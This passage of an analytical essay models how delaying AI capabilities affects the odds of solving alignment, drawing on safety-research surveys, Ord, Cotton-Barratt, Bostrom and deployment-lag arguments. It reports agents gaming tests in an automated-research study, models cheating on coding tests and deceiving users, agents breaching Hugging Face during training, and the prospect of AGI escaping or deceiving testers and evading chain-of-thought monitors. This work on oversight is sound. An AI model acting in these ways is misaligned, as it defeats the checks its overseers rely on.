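Published safety research offers some evidence on b. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examined 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using an AI model to rate how much each central result depended on the most capable models of its time. Of the 477 with enough evidence for a rating, 2.7% needed a frontier model. For 32.9%, stronger models improved the work but weren't essential, and the other 64.4% used weaker models or none.

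The share that needed a frontier model rises to 7.3% among the most cited quarter of papers, and it also varies by field. None of the 43 theory papers depended on strong models or got much help from them. In work on controlling and monitoring AI, 8.9% needed a frontier model, since it's hard to test a method for supervising untrustworthy AI on a model too weak to cause harm.

These figures suggest that researchers could do plenty of work during a short pause, but the figures probably overstate how independent safety research is of the frontier. A paper counts as independent if, for example, it used a small chat model when better ones existed, but a long enough delay would have postponed that small model too. The share of work that used weaker models or none fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models gave researchers something new to study.

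The value of b depends on which results come last, so the 2.7% figure doesn't mean that b is 0.027. If the few results that need frontier models are the last ones missing, the solution has to wait for those models and b is 1. If theory takes longest and doesn't need them, b is 0. The analysis is descriptive and doesn't estimate the effects of a delay.

Another approach is to estimate how much AI already speeds up people's work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. Depending on how the question was worded, the median respondent thought AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. If the same were true of safety research, getting these tools a year later would have reduced researchers' progress over that year by about 30–50%.

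For a delay that starts now, b depends on how much better the next tools would be than today's. In one version of the question, the median respondent reported a factor of 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later. That 1.25-fold improvement would give a b of 0.2 if the solution came at that point. The value of b would be higher if tools kept improving for several more years before the solution arrived.

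All these answers may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average, and METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in the survey. The survey results also don't separate safety researchers from everyone else. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams.

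### The study of automated alignment researchers

The most detailed test of what current AI can do for alignment research is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests).

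Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure at the same time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and then receive the model's scores on three to five tests. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The agents weren't allowed to use the test questions or to copy good behavior from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

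According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on each of the ten failures. The top method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on larger models.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, however, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours.

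The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that agents can cheaply try far more ideas than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

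Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a lab would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full training, reached 72%.

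That result is more encouraging than one from April. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, they scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The two experiments used different problems and methods, so the better result in August isn't good evidence that the newer models caused the improvement.

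### What the study leaves open about b

The August study shows that AI can speed up some alignment research, but estimating b requires comparing researchers with better and worse AI, and Opus 4.8 did the research in all ten main experiments. Someone could make that comparison by giving the same ten problems to several generations of models and measuring how long each takes to reach the same result. If last year's model took twice as long, a year's delay would set this kind of research back by about half a year.

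The study might even be a reason to expect a low b from now on. If a pause began today, labs could still run thousands of copies of Opus 4.8 on alignment research. Researchers would lose only what the next models could do better.

It's also unclear how much of the remaining work resembles these ten problems, each of which had a score that the agents could improve through trial and error. The solution date may depend on problems that have no such score. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which ones matter, and that AI is unlikely to replace human judgment there within 18 months. By contrast, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* predicts a larger average speed-up for safety research than for its author's own work, which is more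 conceptual than most.

Suppose half of the remaining work is like the August experiments and future AI does that half instantly, while the other half still goes at today's speed. Research as a whole then goes twice as fast, and b is at most 0.5. If only a tenth of the work is like the August experiments, b is at most 0.1. So very fast progress on well-defined problems doesn't by itself make a delay useless.

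Chen and colleagues add that failures that appear only over days of work would take much longer to study than those an agent can test in half an hour. They worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. That would worsen the expected margin, but it would also keep b low, because better AI would do less to speed up the solution.

AI might also make the solution seem closer than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these became a reported result, but fixed tests made that cheating easier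 to catch than a subtle error in an argument about a future system. If speed-ups partly consist of unnoticed mistakes, b is lower than researchers' apparent productivity suggests, and waiting for better AI brings the solution forward by less.

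## How much research a year of delay buys in a growing field

In a deadline model, delay helps because people do more safety research before the threshold. How much more depends on the size of the field by then, and the field has been growing for years. One 2025 estimate puts the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 600, rising by about 21% a year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 500 full-time staff in policy, governance and advocacy, a number growing by about 30% a year. If these rates hold and the threshold is six years away, a year added just before it will contain at least three times as much work as this year.

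### From a solution date to a research stock

To include this growth, replace the solution date with an amount of research, again measured in years of work at today's rate. Suppose that researchers find a solution once they have added a required amount, D, to today's research stock. If S(t) is the research they do between now and year t, the outcome is good, with no deployment lag, when

S(C) ≥ D,

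where C is the threshold date. If effort grows at a continuous rate g, then

S(t) = (e^(gt) − 1)/g.

If research effort grows at 25% a year, compounded continuously, and the threshold is 6 years away, researchers will do the equivalent of 13.9 years of work at today's rate from now until the threshold. Delaying the threshold by a year raises that total to 19.0 years, an increase of 5.1 years, or 37%. If effort stayed constant, the same delay would add one year of work to six, an increase of 17%.

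What that does for the chance of success depends on D, and nobody knows D even roughly. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a way to reason about such problems. It treats someone as ignorant of a problem's scale if they would put no more than about 30% of their probability on any tenfold range of difficulty. A simple approximation is then to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty, from a lowest plausible value x to a highest plausible value y. The chance that a stock of z is enough is

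ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Under this rule, every doubling of the stock adds the same amount to the chance of success. A thousandfold range contains almost exactly ten doublings, so each adds 10 percentage points. An increase of 37% is 0.45 of a doubling and adds 4.5 points, and an increase of 17% is 0.22 of a doubling and adds 2.2 points. For example, if the range runs from 1 to 1,000 years of today's work, a year of delay in the growing field raises the chance of success from 38% to 43%.

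| Growth of safety research | Work in the extra year, in years at today's rate | Increase in the stock built since today | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 17% | 2.2 |
| 10% a year | 1.9 | 23% | 3.0 |
| A quarter of today's effort added every year | 2.6 | 25% | 3.2 |
| 25% a year | 5.1 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 50% a year | 26 | 68% | 7.5 |

The middle row describes linear growth, where the field gains the same number of people every year. It deserves some weight because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that a straight line fits the non-technical field well from 2010 to 2025, despite faster growth from around 2023. A line and an exponential curve can fit six years of history about equally well but give quite different forecasts for the seventh year.

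The width of the range matters about as much as the growth rate. At 25% growth, a year of delay adds 6.8 points if D lies somewhere in a hundredfold range and 2.3 points if the range is a millionfold. The assumption of an even spread also fails when people know something definite about the problem. For example, if every solution needed at least 30 years of today's work in routine checking, neither 14 nor 19 years would be enough, so the delay would add nothing. All these gains shrink if a solution may be impossible.

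Two further adjustments have smaller effects. A field that has always grown at 25% a year has already done the equivalent of 4 years of work at today's rate. If that work counts toward a total requirement, a year of delay raises the total from 17.9 to 23.0 years, or by 28%, and the gain from the delay is 3.6 points. Old research may also become less relevant as AI systems change. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes this possibility in a model for funders. If research done from today on loses value at 10% a year, the gain from a year of delay falls from 4.5 to 4.2 points in a growing field, and from 2.2 to 1.6 in a field that doesn't grow. The drop is smaller in a growing field because half of its research is done in the last two years before the threshold, so most of it has had little time to lose value.

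### An extra year of work today

Doubling research for a year adds as much to the stock as delaying the threshold for a year if effort is constant, but less if effort is growing. If funders double this year's effort in a field growing at 25%, they add 1.1 years of today's work, worth 1.1 points, while a year's delay is worth four times as much. To match the delay, they would have to raise effort by 37% and keep it there until the threshold.

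Delaying the threshold by a year still has exactly the same value as finding the solution a year sooner. But to be a year ahead when the threshold arrives, the field needs an extra 5.1 years of work at today's rate. The faster the field grows, the more extra work it takes to get a year ahead.

The comparison changes if extra work makes the field grow. Suppose every result attracts students and money, so that a percentage lead in total work persists. Counting the 4 years of past work, doubling this year's effort puts total work 22% ahead by the end of the year. If that lead lasts until the threshold, the doubled year is worth 2.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the delay. So a program that brings in people who would never have joined may be worth almost as much as a year of delay, but the same hours spent on isolated papers probably won't be.

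### Ord on what to do early

This difference between research and growth is central to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked which kinds of work people should do decades before a danger arrives and which they should leave until later.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. It is hard to tell which work will matter until the danger is close. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI wasn't the largest risk, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific problem was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

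Other kinds of work gain from an early start:

- Course setting means finding out that a large effort is heading the wrong way, which saves more if people learn it sooner.
- Self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organization, pays off over all the years that follow.
- Growth turns one hour of work into many. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours later.

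He also argued for starting some research early because parts of it may have to happen in sequence, as a builder must finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Overall, he advised favoring course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until after that. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or gives a movement a focus.

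That advice depended on a long wait. Ord cited an expert survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. An hour invested in a field growing at 25% a year takes about 18 years to become a hundred hours, and after 6 years it has become only four and a half. Nearsightedness should also be a smaller problem now, because today's models probably resemble the dangerous ones more than anything that existed in 2014. By Ord's reasoning, people who expect the threshold in the early 2030s should do much more direct research now than he advised at the time.

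Nearsightedness also makes delay more valuable, because the research that a delay adds comes last, when people know most about what they need. If the relevance of an hour of research doubles over the next six years and keeps rising at that pace during the delay, a year of delay in the running example is worth 5.8 points instead of 4.5.

In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's copy of the essay, one reader suggested that another reason to start early is that early work is a larger share of the total in a growing field. A second reader replied that whoever takes the easy problems first leaves harder ones to everyone else, so the effects should cancel. He thought early work would have an advantage if the field's growth depended on work already done, but he doubted this was true of AI safety.

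The reply seems right if the deadline is known, because an hour of research adds the same amount to the stock in any year before the threshold. But the first reader's example was a danger that might arrive in 10 years or in 50. If it arrives in 10, only the work done by then counts, and there will be little of it.

### Cotton-Barratt on early thresholds

Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops that point into two models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compares safety work aimed at AI that comes soon (S), within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that comes later (L), in 20 to 70 years.

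The value of a little extra work on either problem, v, is the probability p of facing the problem times the chance m that the extra work solves it. Cotton-Barratt also assumes an even spread over the logarithm of difficulty, under which an extra unit of work helps in proportion to 1/r, where r is all the work people will do before they need the solution. Today's work may be poorly aimed, so he multiplies by a relevance factor n. This gives

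v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

This formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. His other model makes nearly the opposite assumption. Work on each problem grows exponentially, and a 1% increase in the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher forever. Because success depends on the logarithm of that total, the date no longer matters, and

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S),

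where h is the work done up to now. Colleagues at the institute supplied estimates of the ratios.

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work if AI comes later, relative to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work on the later problem, relative to the soon problem | 1 to 10 | 3 |

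Using the medians, the direct effect of extra work is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable for AI that comes soon as for AI that comes later, even though Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early AI much less likely. Counting only the effect on growth, the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to be between these two. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that people might be neglecting the early case.

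The estimates vary too widely to support much more. For the direct effect, multiplying the lowest ones together gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warns that the result also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. His reason for expecting neglect has probably held up best. A person who gives AI a 1% chance of coming soon will look foolish 99% of the time, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably seem a waste afterwards. That pressure is weaker now that Metaculus forecasters put the median date for a first general AI system in 2030, within the period he called soon.

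The same reasoning applies within the next decade. Suppose a field grows at 25% a year and the threshold might be 3 or 9 years away. Suppose also that the research required is between 1 and 1,000 years of work at today's rate, with each tenfold range equally likely.

| Change | Gain if the threshold is 3 years away, in points | Gain if it is 9 years away, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One extra year of work at today's rate | 2.9 | 0.4 |
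| One year of delay | 6.2 | 4.0 |

If the threshold is 3 years away, researchers will do only 4.5 years' worth of work at today's rate before it arrives, so an extra year's worth makes a real difference. If it is 9 years away, they will do 34 years' worth, and the same extra work adds little to the total. Extra work today is largely insurance against an early threshold. A year of delay is also worth more when the threshold is early, but only about one and a half times as much, because the year added contains more research when the threshold is late.

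### When to pause

If safety research effort grows with calendar time, a one-year pause in capability research adds the same amount of safety research whether it happens now, in three years or just before the threshold. In each case the threshold moves from year 6 to year 7, and the safety field goes through the same seven years of growth. Fewer people work on safety during an early pause than during a late one, but the early pause also delays every later stage of AI development by a year, when more people are working on safety.

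A later pause adds more research than an earlier one if safety research grows with AI capability rather than with time. This could happen because frightening systems attract researchers and money, or because better AI makes researchers more productive. Pausing AI progress then also stops the growth in safety research, so a later pause holds it at a higher level. The table assumes that, without a pause, safety research grows 25% a year until the threshold. In the middle column, half of that growth comes from the passage of time and half from rising capability.

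| When the pause begins | Effort follows the calendar | Half and half | Effort follows capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Year 3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Year 6, just before the threshold | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

*Research that a one-year pause adds, in years of work at today's rate.*

No pause in the table adds more than the 5.1 years in the first column. When effort depends on capability, a late pause adds more than an early one only because the early one loses so much.

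It isn't clear which column is closest to the truth. Training researchers takes time whatever AI can do, which suggests that the field grows with calendar time. AI agents can also do alignment research, and their number and skill depend on the models available, which suggests that growth depends on AI capability. A pause might also remove the sense of urgency that brings people into the field, in which case even the last column overstates the benefit of an early pause.

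A late pause may never happen. If effort follows capability, a pause just before the threshold is worth 4.0 points and a pause today is worth 1.0, so someone who could secure only one of them should wait if the late pause has more than about a 25% chance of happening in time. If half of the growth in effort comes from the calendar, the late pause needs a 65% chance. If effort depends on the calendar alone, the two pauses are worth the same, and any doubt about the late one is a reason to pause now.

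A planned pause may not happen, because companies are racing too hard or because a government no longer has the power to stop them. It may also come too late. If the threshold is expected in 6 years, with a standard deviation of 4, a pause planned for year 3 has a 23% chance of starting after the threshold has been crossed, and one planned for year 6 has a 50% chance.

People could agree to pause when AI reaches a certain level of capability rather than on a fixed date, but this works only if they can recognize that level before it's too late. Cook and Corlouer roughly estimate what such a warning might be worth to funders. In their model, a "fire alarm" reveals when AGI will arrive, and funders then spend part of their remaining money on last-minute work. The model maximizes a measure that is essentially the chance that AGI goes well. Compared with no alarm, this measure is 36% higher if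 funders get six months' warning and spend 10% of their remaining money, and 56% higher if they get a year's warning and spend 20%. These results depend on guessed inputs, and the model's alarm is never false or late.

In their model, the alarm raises the best rate of spending beforehand, so saving everything for that moment isn't the best plan. They find that in most cases funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, compared with the 3% at most that they were spending at the time. A late burst of work seems to be worth more if people have prepared for it.

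### Bostrom's two phases

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the best-developed case for a late pause. It divides the time before full deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after that.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on the real one. Once the real system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly while they watch for failures, and use it to help with the research. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". After some months researchers have made the easiest discoveries, and progress slows.

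The table follows one of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In that scenario, launching AGI today has a 20% risk of killing everyone. The yearly rates are Bostrom's assumptions.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI exists | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% |
| Phase 2a, the first months with AGI | 3.6 months | 70% | 10.8% |
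| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% |
| Phase 2d | No end | 2% | Falls slowly |

If companies would otherwise launch AGI as soon as it existed, making Phase 1 a year longer would lower the risk at launch from 15.5% to 14.7%. Pausing for a year after AGI exists would lower it to 8.8%, a reduction more than eight times as large.

But the late pause has that advantage only for its first 16 months. If companies already plan to wait that long, another year reduces the remaining risk by 5% whether it is added in Phase 1 or Phase 2c. Once the late pause has lasted more than six years, a further year does less good than a year in Phase 1 would have done. The scenario is a strong argument for ensuring that some late pause happens, but not against adding an early one.

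Bostrom calculates the best length of the pause by weighing this progress against what people alive today lose by waiting for AGI. In this scenario, he finds that the best pause is about 9 months if the initial risk is 20%, 16 months if it is 50% and 5 years if it is 95%.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly toward AGI and then slow down before deploying it. With an initial risk of 50%, the best option in his calculation would be to skip all five years of Phase 1, if that were possible, and launch after the 16-month pause. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with 20% if Phase 1 ran its normal course, but the benefits of getting AGI five years sooner outweigh the added risk. A deadline model leaves those benefits out, so a slower Phase 1 always helps in that model.

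The case for a late pause depends on two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that access to the newest system produces a large research windfall. The survey of 521 safety papers and posts gives some reason to doubt that access matters so much, since few of the central results needed a frontier model, but it can't settle the question because none of those researchers had AGI to study. The second assumption is that people can keep AGI in a laboratory for months without a catastrophe. If AGI can escape or deceive its testers before it is on the market, the threshold comes at the start of Phase 2, and the most productive months of research come too late.

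A late pause also lets researchers find out how dangerous the system is. In one version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and the system takes another safety test each time researchers cut the remaining risk by 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails each test with 30% probability, so the tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. Even these crude tests change the best plan. In the scenario above, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause by two years and raise the risk slightly, because people stop waiting once a system keeps passing. Testing helps only if whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

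### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several affect the choice of when to pause. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. In the case where effort follows capability, pausing today would then gain 1.0 points but lose the 4.0 points from pausing just before the threshold. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause and create an overhang. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban if each new group of decision-makers finds a reason to wait a little longer.

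Other dangers depend more on who carries out the pause. Work could move to less careful developers, less cooperative countries, or, if national security is exempt, military programs with less oversight. Badly written rules could occupy safety staff with paperwork, and strict enforcement could require a level of control over computing that a government might abuse. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he grants that even a failed campaign might bring more money to safety research.

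He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. By his numbers, the remaining risk falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months, so even a lead of a few months may be enough for the most valuable part of the pause.

A longer pause requires government action. If American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced as they approach dangerous systems, neither has a lead that would let it pause alone, but Bostrom thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest computing centers are idle. Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate in the few months when it would help most, so anyone who prefers a late pause has reason to start arranging it well beforehand.

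## The lag between finding a solution and using it

If researchers find an alignment method during a late pause, it protects nobody until developers use it. With a deployment lag of L, researchers have to find the method by C − L instead of by C. In the running example, where the threshold is 6 years away on average, an 18-month lag leaves researchers an average of 4.5 years.

The average margin falls from −4 to −5.5 years, and the chance of success is

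Φ(−5.5/8.9) = 27%,

compared with 33% if developers could use a solution on the day researchers found it. Removing the lag would win back those 6 points, exactly as much as delaying the threshold by 18 months.

| Deployment lag | Chance of success | Value of a year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 31% | 3.9 |
| 18 months | 27% | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 22% | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 16% | 2.7 |

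The last column falls because a longer lag moves the average margin further below zero, which leaves fewer near misses that an extra year would turn into successes. Uncertainty about the lag hardly matters here, because even a standard deviation of 18 months would widen the spread of the margin only from 8.9 to 9.1 years.

A lag does more damage in a growing field, because the research that comes too late to use is done when the field is busiest. If effort grows at 25% a year and the threshold is 6 years away, researchers do 13.9 years of work at today's rate before it arrives, but only 8.3 of them in the first 4.5 years. An 18-month lag wastes 40% of the research, compared with 25% if effort stayed constant. If the amount of research required could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, as in the earlier examples, the lag lowers the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points in the growing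 field and 4.2 in the constant one.

### Wentworth's estimate

The 18-month figure comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022). In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, he estimated that people would need about 18 months to implement the best idea available at any given time, run some basic tests and deploy it. He meant this as an upper bound, since complicated software projects generally take up to 18 months. He thought the real figure was probably under 6 months, but allowed for people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. He also thought that a competent team that needs more than 18 months has run into an unsolved research problem.

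Wentworth concluded that anyone who expects AI to take off later than that should look for better ideas instead of implementing today's. A reader called sudo asked whether people with short timelines should then prioritize shortening the gap, for example by paying engineers to build the best current idea into the models companies run. That might waste money if AI is decades away but be very important if it is close. Wentworth answered that dates do matter if there is a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months, but that most forecasters at the time were very confident there wasn't.

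Many are less confident now. In October 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system gave a 25% chance of one arriving before March 2028, about 17 months later. Such a system isn't necessarily dangerous, but by Wentworth's own rule, implementing today's best ideas now deserves a good share of the effort.

The reader's argument is strongest if the threshold is so close that even a solution found today would come into use too late at the usual pace, because faster deployment might still get it into use in time. The lag can't fall below zero, though, so shortening an 18-month lag can gain at most 18 months.

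Another commenter doubted that anyone would count backward from a forecast and start implementing on the right day. That day is C − L, and nobody knows C in advance. He thought people would do better to watch the developments the forecast depends on and start implementing once those are proceeding as forecast.

Developers can also shorten the lag by preparing before anyone has a solution. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to Wentworth, recommends starting now to build a secure environment for testing dangerous models, because people will need one whichever method they test. It puts the chance of an explosive takeoff within five years at roughly 5%. In that case, a self-improving AI would become uncontrollable within a month or two. Even a six-month lag, Wentworth's optimistic figure, would then be far too long, and only safeguards already in place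 would help.

### Where the time goes

The lag covers several kinds of work, and more engineers would speed up only some of them. The durations below are invented and add up to 18 months.

| Step | Example length |
|---|---|
| Recognizing that the solution works | 5 months |
| Adapting it to frontier models | 3 months |
| Training the models and testing them | 4 months |
| Adoption by every other developer that could cross the threshold | 6 months |

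If AI agents halve the time for adapting, training and testing, that saves 3.5 months and adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of success in the standing example. The other 11 months of the lag depend mostly on how quickly people can agree, first that the evidence is good enough and then that they should all act on it.

OpenAI went through the engineering steps on a small scale in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. Staff turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. This work didn't require a new theory of alignment, but OpenAI restored limited access only after it was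 done.

Developers may also have to adapt a method more than once, as with chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing, and how much control it has over what it writes. Better pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text) and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but take the results together to mean that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

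A safeguard that works today can fail on a later model, so the lag matters at each new capability level as well as the current one. If developers need eight months to adapt a method and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the newest models will never have the safeguard in time unless developers start adapting it for each generation early enough.

### The slowest developer counts

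Any developer that crosses the threshold without the solution can cause the catastrophe, so one company's success isn't enough. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all learn of a solution in year 5.

| Developer | Reaches the threshold | Time needed to adopt the solution | Solution in use | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Year 6 | 6 months | Year 5.5 | 6 months |
| Birch | Year 6.5 | 1 year | Year 6 | 6 months |
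| Cedar | Year 7 | 2.5 years | Year 7.5 | −6 months |

Alder and Birch are ready with six months to spare, but Cedar isn't, and the catastrophe comes in year 7. Getting Cedar to adopt the solution seven months sooner would prevent it, while helping Alder move faster would change nothing.

In general, if developer i reaches the threshold at Cᵢ and needs Lᵢ to adopt the solution, the margin is

M = the smallest value of Cᵢ − A − Lᵢ among all developers.

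If all developers reach the threshold at about the same time, the slowest adopter determines the margin. A company that reaches it much later has more time to adopt the solution. If Cedar reached the threshold in year 8, it would have six months to spare despite its slow adoption. The example may also be slightly too pessimistic, because Alder's and Birch's aligned systems might help to contain Cedar's.

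Adding developers makes it less likely that everyone is ready. If each has an 80% chance of adopting the solution in time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 51% for three developers and 33% for five.

Safeguards also cost money, so a developer can gain an advantage by adopting them late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for something else. One slow company can also slow others. The news site AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's safety framework under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Alder had such a clause, it could lose its six months to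 spare because of Cedar's delay.

At the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared standards that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability level. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this somewhat weakened its competitive position and it didn't know whether other labs applied comparable standards. A company in that position can measure its own lag but not the slowest adopter's, which is the L that matters. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards,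 and without enforcement the slowest adopter might ignore them.

### How long real safety methods have taken

No one has yet found a complete alignment solution, so nobody can measure L directly. But public records show when people proposed some partial methods and how widely developers use them.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that chain-of-thought monitoring had already helped them catch models cheating on coding tests and deceiving users. The lag to first use was therefore about zero. But 17 months later, in August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it still hadn't applied monitoring to every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on its own use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models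 at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it extended the rule to all use with tools.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, 20 months after the first report, monitoring covered every internal deployment that used tools, but only "most" settings across all internal and external deployment.

The missing coverage may have mattered in the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed its records of the incident through the expanded system, the system raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened, so the system might do less well against a new kind of failure. Still, the incident is a clear example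 of a known method that developers hadn't yet applied where it was needed.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, have taken longer. Other industries had long used them when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

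On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal and external deployment.

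Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the planned procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice at the time. In November it announced that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

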